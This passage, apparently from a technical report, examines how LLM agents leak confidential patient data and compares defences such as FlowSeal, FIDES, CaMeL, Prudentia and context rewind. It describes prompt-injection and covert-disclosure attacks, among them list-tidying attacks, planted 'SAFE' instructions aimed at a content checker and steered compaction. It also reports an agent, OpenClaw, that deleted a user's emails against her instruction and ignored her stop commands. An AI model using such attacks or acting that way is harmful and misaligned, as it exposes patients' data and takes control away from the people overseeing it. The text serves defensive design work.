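| One of eight standard replies, sent in any minute of an hour | 8 × 60 = 480 | 8.9 bits |
| Ten replies, each chosen from eight | 8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion | 30 bits |

A nine-digit record number has a billion possible values, or 29.9 bits, so ten harmless-looking replies are enough to reveal it. Four replies are enough if the observer also notes the minute each one arrives.

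These figures are upper limits. The replies reveal nothing about the record if the agent would have chosen the same ones whatever it contained. To send a record number through standard replies, the agent would also need a code, which an attacker could supply in a planted instruction. The agent can reveal information through the eight entries without a code. If someone asks it to correct a list of true and false statements about a patient, doing the job well reveals which statements are true.

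A low-capacity choice can still do harm, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a patient is having chemotherapy. Small releases also add up. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if an electronic wallet reveals only whether the balance covers a payment, many payments could still reveal the whole balance. Similarly, if a test result is a whole number from 0 to 127, someone can find it in seven questions by asking each time whether it is above a number they choose.

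A per-session limit would not prevent this, because E remembers answers from earlier sessions. The clinic's software should keep a running total for each patient and recipient across sessions, and refer the next request to A when the total reaches a set limit. The total counts important and trivial bits equally, so someone still has to decide which questions the agent may answer.

### What a visible block reveals

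A refusal can also reveal information. Buiras and colleagues show that a label can leak a secret on its own. In their example, a program stores a value in a public variable only if a secret is true. Doing so raises the variable's label to secret, so code that can inspect the label can determine whether the secret is true without reading the secret itself.

A visible block can reveal a session's label in the same way. Suppose E asks for two patients' appointment times in separate sessions. E receives the first patient's time immediately, but the software blocks the second reply and reports that the session contains protected health data. E can infer that the agent opened the second patient's record, and may guess why.

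Myers and Liskov prefer to check programs before they run, partly because a check that fails at run time can leak information about the program's data. The clinic has to check during the session, since nobody knows in advance what the model will write, but it can make the result less visible. The software could send the same acknowledgement to everyone who asks for an appointment time, and give the reason for a block only to A. If approved answers take an hour and all others arrive within seconds, the delay still reveals which answers were approved, so the software should send both kinds on the same schedule.

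### How FlowSeal checks a message

FlowSeal allows more messages than a block based on the session's label, because it checks whether the text reveals anything. Its designers were responding to three ways of getting an agent to disclose information without making an obvious request:

- The attacker presents the disclosure as a contribution to shared work, as in the example described earlier.
- The attacker asks the agent to tidy a list of true and invented facts, and the entries that remain show which ones are true.
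- The attacker makes the request in one place and has the agent put the information in another, while its direct reply says only that the task is complete.

Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their tests. FlowSeal works in the following steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the owner registers each sensitive record and the recipients who may have it. Software can also take this information from existing access lists.
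2. When the agent reads something, a program called the interceptor looks for registered records in the result and adds them to the exposure record. Anything derived from several records needs permission for all of them.
3. When the agent calls a tool that writes or shares, the interceptor identifies the recipient and the text.
4. It allows the call if the owner has approved the recipient, and blocks it if the recipient is on a blacklist.
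5. For other recipients, it sends the text to a separate language model, the content checker, along with any exposed records they may not have. The checker answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
6. If the answer is "BLOCKED", the agent can rewrite the message or ask the owner for permission.

The checker is instructed to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record. Because it can compare the text with the records, it can catch a reworded diagnosis that a pattern-matching filter would miss.

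### What the tests found

Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with five other defences in 105 simulated scenarios, running each scenario three times. Three of the five, including the consent procedure described earlier, were sets of instructions that an automated search had developed. The other two were a general privacy prompt and a language model that filtered outgoing messages. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked.

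| Attack | Five other defences | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to shared work | 31.8–89.9% | 0.5% |
| Tidying a mixed list | 54.2–75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in different places | 13.3–63.9% | 2.2% |

With the simplest of the three sets of instructions from the automated search, the agent leaked least under all three attacks and completed the largest number of harmless tasks. With the filter on outgoing messages, it completed only 25.1% of these tasks. The comparison includes no other system that tracks labels, such as FIDES, so it doesn't show whether FlowSeal would do better than one.

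FlowSeal's 72.4% completion rate covers tasks that needed no sensitive information. A separate test used legitimate requests for sensitive records, where the data's owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the authorised items in that test, while the four other defences delivered 61.0–85.6%. Its agent asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with about once for the others. The 32.7% figure is more relevant to the clinic's email to E, which is closer to this test than to the tasks that needed no sensitive information.

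The researchers also ran the list-tidying attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts with invented data. They compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, which uses a language model to advise the agent but doesn't block anything. With PrivacyChecker, 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked, and at least one leaked in 48% of runs, while none leaked with FlowSeal. However, the test counted a leak only if the agent wrote a sensitive fact word for word on a Notion page, so it would have missed paraphrases. It would also have missed facts revealed only by which entries the agent left in place, which is how this attack is meant to leak them.

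In the simulations, an agent with FlowSeal cost less than two cents more per run than an agent with no defence, and took 37% longer. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, which is no longer a leading model. Results for the shared-work attack were similar with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no newer.

### What the theorem guarantees

Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal lets an agent send content derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". This follows from the design, because once the agent has read a protected record, the interceptor routes every write for an unapproved recipient through the checker.

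The theorem would hold however bad the checker was, because each leak the checker allowed would count as a mistake by the checker. When the researchers replaced it with one that always answered "SAFE", 24.9% of items leaked in the shared-work attack. The theorem guarantees that every write to an unapproved recipient gets checked, but confidentiality still depends on how accurate the checker is.

Accuracy also seems to depend on how often the agent tries to disclose something. FlowSeal gives the agent privacy instructions, which Shim and colleagues say are not critical to security because the interceptor works without them. But when they removed the instructions, leakage in the same attack rose from 0.5% to 8.8%. A likely explanation is that the agent attempted more disclosures and the checker missed some of them.

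The checker has several known weaknesses:

- It can miss a sensitive fact that the agent has paraphrased or put inside a longer sentence.
- It has nothing to compare with a record that nobody registered. In one test, a health detail leaked for this reason.
- It examines one write at a time, so a fact spread over several messages might pass in pieces.
- It reads the agent's draft, which an attacker may have influenced. The draft could include an instruction to answer "SAFE", a possibility the tests did not cover.

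Some leaks may have nothing to do with the checker, since 1.3% of items still leaked when it blocked every message. The paper doesn't explain why. The language model that judged the leaks may have made mistakes, or the agent may have used calls that the interceptor didn't check. FlowSeal runs any tool that its lists don't classify, and it doesn't check what the agent sends through reading tools. If someone listed web search as a reading tool, the agent could put a diagnosis in a query. The clinic's defaults block both unclassified tools and live searches after exposure.

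FlowSeal also allows writes to approved recipients without checking the text. The design is supposed to limit each approval to particular records, but the clinic would have to verify that the software does so. If it doesn't, A's permission to send E one appointment time could expose the whole record to E.

A low leak rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If one run in 50 leaks, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of causing at least one leak. Blocked attempts can also help the attacker. In one example, FlowSeal prevented the disclosure, but the agent then created a page on which it refused to share the information. The attacker could infer from the refusal that there was something to protect.

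### Approval, content checks and fixed choices

The clinic could have a person approve each release, use a content checker, or limit the agent to a fixed list of outputs, but each method misses different leaks.

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Human approval | Information hidden in wording or timing, facts spread over many messages, and anything the approver doesn't read carefully |
| Content checker | Paraphrases, unregistered records, facts spread over several messages, and instructions aimed at the checker |
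| Fixed choices | What a particular choice implies, and information that builds up over repeated choices |

A person knows things that the software does not. For example, A knows that E needs the appointment time and that the word "oncology" in a room name would reveal too much. But A sees only the draft and cannot tell whether the agent would have suggested a different time for a patient with a different diagnosis.

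A's attention is also limited. GAAP interrupts users frequently, and some choose "Always Allow". This suggests that the clinic should not depend on A to catch every leak, though it doesn't show how often people approve a harmful release.

A content checker can reduce the number of permission requests by letting through messages it classifies as safe. FlowSeal, for example, consults the owner only after its software has flagged a message as needing permission. But A never sees the messages that the checker wrongly approves. For patient records, the clinic should use the checker to highlight suspicious phrases in drafts that A will read anyway, and should not let it approve messages to unauthorised recipients by itself.

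An agent that can only pick from fixed choices has no free text in which to put a diagnosis. FIDES similarly uses typed outputs, for example limiting an answer to yes or no. For the email to E, the agent could choose one of 40 available times, and ordinary software could copy it into a standard message. The choice carries at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. A could approve the format once and then check only the recipient and the time, which takes far less attention than reading a new draft.

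The appointment time can still reveal more than the calculation shows. If the clinic gives 90-minute appointments only to chemotherapy patients, E can work out the diagnosis from the length of the slot, even if someone read the email carefully before approving it. E needs to know the length to run the reception desk, but the clinic could book other long treatments into the same kind of slot so that the length no longer identifies one diagnosis. Otherwise, A has to decide whether E may know which patients are having chemotherapy and, if so, add E to the permitted readers for that fact.

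## Keeping sensitive data out of the deciding model's context

The clinic needs approvals and content checks because the model that writes the email to E has the patient record in its context window. If the record never enters that window, the session isn't exposed and P, its set of permitted readers, doesn't shrink. The agent can often still do its job, since it can send a document without reading it.

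### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between them. If A asks for a summary of the latest email, the following happens:

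1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it, but gives the privileged model only the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model writes a reply containing $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on A's screen.

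An instruction planted in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call. Willison let the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the controller has checked that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats it.

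Willison designed the pattern to defend against prompt injection, but it can also protect secrets if the quarantined model is the one that reads patient records. From here on, "the deciding model" means the one that chooses actions, and "the isolated model" means the one that reads the hidden data.

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that researchers at Google DeepMind identified a flaw in this pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The isolated model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The deciding model would then send the document to the attacker without seeing the address.

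In DeepMind's system, CaMeL, the deciding model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before sending an email, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is trusted, and asks the user if not. The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the policies for these checks.

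CaMeL can also keep data from the deciding model's host, which receives the user's request but no tool results. The clinic could plan with a powerful hosted model and read records with a smaller one on its own computers. The host would still learn whatever A typed, so a request to "rebook the chemotherapy" would reveal the treatment.

### Forwarding a lab result without reading it

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a tool result only if reading it would tighten the session's label. Suppose the clinic's agent has read the staff schedule, so P contains all five staff members. A asks it to send a new lab result to the doctor who ordered it. The result has a field for the doctor's name, which all staff may read, and a field for the findings, which only A, B and C may read. With sets of permitted readers, FIDES would work like this:

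1. The deciding model requests the lab result.
2. The software checks the label of each field. Showing the findings to the model would remove D and E from P, so the software stores them in a variable called #lab_1.findings, along with their label.
3. The model receives the doctor's name, which is B, and the name of the variable.
4. The model requests an email to B with #lab_1.findings as its text.
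5. The software replaces the variable's name with the findings, checks that B may read them, and sends the email.

The software hides a value v whenever P is not a subset of R(v). After this task, P still contains everyone on staff, so the agent can update the schedule or write to D. Hiding values therefore reduces label creep without requiring a new session.

FIDES can also set different rules for different parts of a call. For example, it can require an email's recipient to come from trusted data while allowing the body to include text from the web. This would stop the attack on Bob's document, because the address came from untrusted notes.

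FIDES enforces these rules with ordinary software, not the model. In Costa and colleagues' algorithm, the model chooses which variables to use, but before every tool call the software compares the labels with a fixed policy and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

### When the next action depends on the data

Suppose A then asks the agent to book a follow-up appointment, urgent if the findings are abnormal and routine otherwise. The deciding model has only the name of the variable that holds the findings, so it can't choose which to book.

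Costa and colleagues use this difference to classify tasks. Write S(d) for the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is d, where an action may refer to a hidden value by name. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

A task is data independent if the same calls work whatever the data contains, and data dependent otherwise. Forwarding the findings is data independent, because it takes the same two calls whatever the findings are. Booking the follow-up is data dependent, because the right booking depends on whether the findings are normal.

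Some data-independent tasks still need a model to process the text. If A wants B to receive a summary, the deciding model can request one from the isolated model and forward it to B without reading it.

| Task | Kind | What the deciding model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Send B the findings | Data independent | One variable name |
| Send B a summary of the findings | Data independent, with an isolated model | Two variable names |
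| Book an urgent or routine follow-up | Data dependent | An answer of "yes" or "no" |

For the follow-up, the deciding model sends the isolated model a query about whether the findings call for an urgent appointment, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no. Constrained decoding prevents the isolated model from producing anything else. The software stores the answer in a new variable, which the deciding model can then request to inspect.

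A free-text answer could contain the entire lab report or an instruction to the deciding model, while a yes-or-no answer is too short to contain either. FIDES therefore adds each value's type to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then longer lists of choices, then free text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer influence actions that free text from the same source could not.

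This protects better against planted instructions than against disclosure, because a single "yes" is very unlikely to hijack an agent but can still disclose a diagnosis. After the deciding model inspects the answer, the clinic's software should reduce P to {A, B, C} unless A has authorized releasing that answer.

Which data types are safest also depends on whether the threat is prompt injection or a data leak. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting the isolated agent pass on integers and a few other types, but never free text. An integer is a poor way to deliver an instruction, but one with no upper limit could encode a whole lab report. For patient data, the clinic should allow only choices from a short list and numbers within a narrow range.

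The original FIDES also lets the deciding model inspect the full contents of a variable, and the variable's label then applies to the session. The version tested in *MAS-Guard* (2026) shows the deciding model only yes-or-no answers and choices from a list.

### Plans with branches

The deciding model doesn't need even a one-word answer if it writes both alternatives into its plan. *SPA* describes a system in which the model writes a complete plan, which can include branches, before any tool runs. For the clinic, the plan might be to book the first free slot if the findings are abnormal and a slot next month otherwise. Ordinary software follows the right branch and keeps the choice out of the model's context.

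E can still see the booking in the schedule and infer the result. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of this kind of indirect leak, in which a plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the isolated model's answer. Labels that follow only copied data don't stop this. In SPA, the booking would inherit the findings' label, so the clinic's software would ask A before making it.

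Fixing the plan in advance makes the agent less flexible. If a plan breaks a rule, SPA ends the request, and the model can't revise the plan. SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark without its information-flow checks and 29.0% with them. Most of the loss came from tasks that used data from untrusted sources in actions that required trusted data. In a clinic, this approach suits routine tasks, whose steps staff can plan in advance, better than open-ended requests.

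### The isolated model's own exposure

The isolated model reads the findings, so the agent still includes an exposed model. This exposure is easier to contain because the model has no tools and its output goes into a labelled variable. The clinic's software can also give the model a fresh context window for each question, so that nothing from one patient's record affects the answer about another.

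The host of the isolated model receives everything that model reads. Costa and colleagues used the same model for both the deciding and isolated roles, as did Kolluri and colleagues in their later tests. If the clinic did this with a hosted model, the host would receive the findings even though the deciding model never did. To prevent this, the clinic would have to run the isolated model on its own computers.

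The isolated model is also vulnerable when it reads secrets and untrusted text together. In another example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a planted instruction makes the isolated model quote private notes in its reply to an email. The plan already included sending the reply, so the attacker didn't need to add a tool call. If the reply inherits the notes' label, the software can refuse to send it. The clinic should also avoid giving the isolated model private material it doesn't need to answer a question.

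### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, combined with 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policy checks turned off, 21 still succeeded against FIDES, because the deciding model could inspect untrusted variables and then continue as usual. No attacks succeeded against either agent with the checks on. These counts exclude attacks that the researchers judged the benchmark had wrongly scored as successful.

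Hiding data therefore mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under the same checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed using OpenAI's o1 when there was no attack. Both models are now old.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
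| Messaging | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 8 points more with GPT-4o. Travel was an exception because the policy allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text brought little benefit.

FIDES recovered much less of the loss in banking and messaging. About 43% of those tasks were data dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to block because an attacker could have written the file.

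The results are less informative about protecting patient records, because in these tests FIDES hid untrusted data but not confidential data, and it didn't use constrained decoding. The email policy also let the agent send confidential data to someone not permitted to read it, as long as the session contained only trusted material. That policy would allow the email telling E about chemotherapy. The clinic would need a policy that checks the recipient's permission every time.

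### Planning around the restrictions

An agent without access to the rules may inspect a variable unnecessarily and then need approval for everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES to address this and presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. Their agent, Prudentia, has access to its current label and the policy for each tool. Before it inspects a variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. At the clinic, such an agent could write to D before reading a patient record, because reading the record would restrict what it could send to D.

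Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. For example, if an email contains ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once before the agent reads it. Without that endorsement, the user may have to approve ten separate actions.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how often an agent would need a person to step in. For each run, they counted the calls that the policy didn't allow, written v. They then calculated two figures:

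- HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completed.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completed with v ≤ k. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completed without any help.

The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The ordinary agent needed approval for every action with significant consequences.

| Agent | Completed without help | Completed with unlimited help | HITL load |
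|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks as FIDES overall but needed less than a fifth as many approvals. It needed none on WASP, whose browser tasks were all data independent. However, the approach seems to depend on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of the AgentDojo tasks without help, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and cost roughly twice as much per task.

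The researchers assumed that a person would approve every call a successful task needed. The figures therefore show how many prompts A would receive, but not whether A would read them carefully. HITL load also leaves out failed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing the tasks that need the most approvals.

These tests, like those of FIDES, hid only untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar shortcut for declassification, because whether someone may release private information depends heavily on the situation. Even if A endorsed a lab report as genuine, E would still not be allowed to read it.

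Prudentia would also need a change before it could hide confidential data. Once it inspects one variable without endorsement, it reveals all the others, since the session already counts as untrusted and revealing more can't lower its trust further. With sets of permitted readers, each additional variable revealed could remove more readers. If the agent inspected the lab findings and the software also revealed the supplier contract, P would shrink from {A, B, C} to {A}.

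### Wrong labels, visible counts and guesses

The software hides data in a variable only if the data's label requires it. If someone types a diagnosis into the field for the doctor's name, which all staff may read, the deciding model receives it. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The clinic can't do the same because it doesn't know in advance what will go wrong. Costa and colleagues also note that the addresses on an email may not include everyone who has seen it, so even a sensible rule for assigning readers can be wrong.

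The structure of a result can reveal information even when its contents are hidden. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to find the messaging channel with the fewest messages. FIDES's simpler variant replaced each message with a variable name, and the model found the right channel by counting the names. A list of hidden chemotherapy appointments would show how many the patient had. If that number is sensitive, the software should store the whole list in one variable. It may also have to hide whether the list is empty.

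A model may also guess what it can't see. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading any of them. No protected information leaked, but the model had little basis for its decision. The clinic's booking tool could prevent similar guesses about follow-up appointments by refusing an urgent booking unless the request includes the isolated model's answer.

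### Smaller results, masking and credential injection

The clinic can often avoid exposure without a second model by making its tools return less. For the original errand, the agent needs to know how long the appointment should be, but not why, so a tool that returns only "60 minutes" could replace the one that opens the whole record. A should first check that no length identifies a particular treatment. If A then decides that all staff may know appointment lengths, the agent can book the slot and write to E without further approval.

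When a task needs a longer document, software can redact it by deleting the sensitive parts before the model receives it. Masking replaces those parts with placeholders such as "PATIENT_1", which the software can turn back into a name when it sends a message to someone allowed to see the name. Shim and colleagues mention AirGapAgent, which uses redaction to limit what outside services receive, and GUIGuard and TRAP, which protect sensitive parts of a screen or individual fields before they reach the agent.

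Both methods work best when sensitive data has its own field. In a doctor's letter, the software has to find the sensitive data first, and could easily miss a sentence such as "she starts her second cycle on Monday". The details left after redaction may also identify the patient. The clinic should keep the original label on a redacted letter unless someone with authority has checked the letter.

Credential injection applies the same idea to passwords and access keys. An agent almost never needs to read a password to use it, because the rest of the request doesn't depend on what the password is. The model requests a call to a named service, and the software adds the password just before sending the request. The coding assistant described earlier, which read a whole configuration file to find one token, would not have needed to open the file.

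The software must tie each credential to the service it belongs to. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent send a request to an attacker's server, and the software would attach the credential. The software should also remove the credential from anything the service returns, since some error messages repeat the request that caused them. Even then, a hijacked agent could misuse the account without seeing the credential, so the clinic should limit each credential to the operations the agent needs.

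## Removing exposure from context, memory and logs

The deciding model might read a patient record because the task requires it or because the record was mislabeled. Either way, the session's permitted readers shrink to {A, B, C}. For the agent to write freely to D and E again, the clinic has to remove the record from everything that can shape the agent's later output. The context window is the easiest place to start.

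### Returning to the point before the read

While a model is in use, its weights stay fixed and it carries nothing over from one request to the next. Its next output depends only on the weights, the text it receives and chance. Write c for the contents of the context window just before the agent opened the record, r for the record, and t for all the text added afterwards. The probability of an output y is then

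p(y | c, r, t)

If the software removes both r and t, the probability of each output y becomes p(y | c), the same as for an agent that reached this point without ever opening the record. No test of the model's behaviour could distinguish the two agents, so the rewind undoes the exposure exactly.

In the exposure record shown earlier, the agent opened the staff schedule at 09:02 and the patient record at 09:03. Rolling the session back to 09:02 removes the patient record but keeps A's request and the schedule, so P again contains all five staff members. A fresh session would also remove the patient record, but the agent would have to read the schedule again. Resetting the stored label, as in Microsoft's ratchet tutorial, is justified only if the text of the patient record has been removed too.

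Prompt caching doesn't undermine this argument. A prompt cache saves intermediate calculations so that the host doesn't have to repeat them for every request. According to OpenAI's caching guide, its cache saves them for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them only if that whole beginning matches. A rewound request can reuse the calculations for c, but not those for r, because r is no longer in the prompt.

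But the software must send only c. Some hosts store the conversation so that the next request can refer to it. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* (2026) lists one such service, the Interactions API, which stores conversations by default. If the clinic's software deleted the record from its own copy but continued the stored conversation, the host would feed the record back to the model.

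### What a rewind can miss

Deleting r and keeping t is a common shortcut, but t can still reveal what was in r. The clinic's agent may have written "I'll book 90 minutes because of the chemotherapy" just after reading the record, and that sentence stays. Even a bland message in t may reflect a choice the agent made because of the diagnosis. Some agents use this shortcut to save space, replacing old tool results with placeholders. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, this worked as well as summarising and cost less.

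Information can also leave the context window before the software rewinds it:

| Where it went | Example | What the clinic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the session | "Patient needs long slots for treatment" | Discard it and return to the original text from before the read |
| A memory note | "Book this patient on Mondays" | Delete it and anything later derived from it |
| A file | A draft letter in the working folder | Restore the folder's earlier state |
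| A sub-agent's context window | Instructions that mention the diagnosis | End the sub-agent's session |
| An outside system | A 90-minute booking in the schedule | Reverse it if possible, and keep the record's label on it if not |

The last row matters even when the clinic wants to keep the booking, because if the rewound agent reopens the schedule and finds the long appointment, it can infer part of what the software removed.

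Rewind features in existing products don't cover all of this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restore an earlier conversation and undo edits to files. According to Anthropic, it can't undo changes made by commands the agent ran, such as deleting or moving a file, and in the developer version it doesn't track edits by sub-agents. Claude Code can also summarise the later part of a session instead of removing it, which frees space but may leave the diagnosis in the summary.

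The argument for exact rewind also assumes that the record didn't affect the decision to rewind. Suppose the software rewinds only when a record mentions chemotherapy, and the agent then repeats a question it has already asked E. E can infer the diagnosis from the repetition. Retries can reveal more. If the rewound agent writes eight drafts and software with access to the record picks which one to send, the choice can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the record, even though the model wrote every draft without it.

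The clinic can avoid this by setting the rule in advance, for example by rewinding after every booking, whatever the record contains. The software also shouldn't explain the rewind to the agent, because a note such as "avoid mentioning oncology" would put the diagnosis back into the agent's context.

### Telling the model to forget

Leaving the record in place and telling the model to ignore it is much simpler than removing it, but the argument above then gives no guarantee, because the model receives c, r, t and an extra instruction. Experiments with such instructions have had mostly poor results.

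*Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a stream of updates to the same items and asked for recent values. Older values tended to interfere with the answers. The researchers then inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to an item, just before most of the text that held the answer. Accuracy improved only marginally, even though ignoring the old values would have helped the models answer correctly.

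Telling a model not to mention something may make it more likely to do so. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, built 5,000 prompts with instructions such as "do not mention X" and varied the text that followed. The forbidden concept consistently became more likely to come up right after the instruction, and the effect was stronger after longer distracting passages or ones related in meaning. Repetitive text helped the models suppress the concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a milder effect in models' internal states, where a suppressed concept was harder to recover than one mentioned normally but far easier than one that was absent. An instruction leaves the sensitive data in the context, so only deletion produces the absent case.

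A test with fictional characters is closer to the clinic's problem. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), 11 open-weight models played characters in scenes that included speech the character could not hear or understand. Stating explicitly that the character didn't speak the language cut the net use of what was said by 32.7 percentage points. Even with that statement, net use fell below 20% for only three models and stayed between 39% and 69% for six. Most of the models could answer correctly when asked what the character could understand, so they often used the information even though they could identify the restriction.

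There is evidence that models can ignore irrelevant text. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) describes a model that learned to add numbers with only a slight loss of accuracy when passages of Shakespeare surrounded the sums. That result may not apply to the clinic's agent, because a diagnosis is very relevant to booking an appointment. Models seem to vary in how they handle relevant material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites one experiment in which models grading answers shifted their scores towards earlier ones they had been told to disregard, and another in which they often ignored a wrong reference answer. The clinic can't predict whether its agent will ignore the diagnosis or be influenced by it on a given day.

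### Leaks in the reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can leave a secret out of its answer but include it in its reasoning, which may then reach a log, a screen or the model's next request.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) measured leaks in the reasoning and answers of four families of models that held protected records about third parties. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information only in the reasoning. Turning on reasoning for Qwen3 8B reduced the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for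 any model.

Earlier tests also found that models put sensitive data in their reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), researchers told models to write placeholders such as "<address>" in their reasoning, but the models still used at least one real value 19% to 78% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave a password to someone who wasn't entitled to it, but often included it in the reasoning summaries that Google's service returned. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports that reasoning lowered leakage in four models' final answers only from 89.4% to 81.4%, on 1,000 tasks where the agent could piece together private information from several tools.

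Most of these are small or older models, and the rates would probably differ for a current leading one. For any model, though, the reasoning belongs to t, so a rewind has to remove it, and the software should treat it as carrying the record's label wherever it goes.

### When a shortened context loses the instruction

Long sessions eventually fill the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier conversation and the software replaces it with the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two widely used agent frameworks among the products that do this.

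Compaction discards most of the text in an agent's context, but nobody controls which parts, so it may not remove a sensitive record. It can keep a diagnosis, which seems important to the task, and drop the instruction not to share it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control this way of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using to sort her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. In posts reproduced by Willison, Yue says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting emails in bulk. She sent "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but it carried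 on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

This is Yue's own diagnosis of a single incident, but controlled tests make it plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced ConPACT, a set of 750 test cases in which users specify a task and constraints on how to do it. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, summaries preserved only 17% of these constraints on average, while a separate step that extracted and pinned the constraints preserved most of them.

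*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed for models with very long context windows, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice the problem. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker could also exploit compaction by steering the summary into leaving out a legitimate restriction, without planting any new instruction.

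Pinning helps, but the clinic's restriction doesn't rely on it, because the software keeps P outside the model and should leave it unchanged after compaction. If the software saves the full conversation to disk before compaction, as some of the tested versions did, that file is another copy of the record to delete.

### Deleting facts from a memory store

A memory store is harder to clean than a context window, because later sessions may have built on what an earlier one saved. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes mem0, a memory system for agents. When new messages arrive, mem0 finds related memories and passes both to a language model, which writes new memories. These derived memories all remain after the original message is deleted. In one test, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 of them.

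Deleting a memory can leave further copies in the underlying storage. To search by meaning, a memory system stores an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. After a deletion, the old embedding may remain in the index file and the old text in unused parts of the database, and backups keep both. One version of mem0 also wrote the text of each deleted memory to its history table.

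Many systems are designed to make old memories harder to retrieve, not to erase them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that the most common approach is to let old memories fade, so searches return them less often. The right query can still bring them back. Other systems, such as Kumiho, covered in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), keep every old version for auditing but exclude old versions from normal searches.

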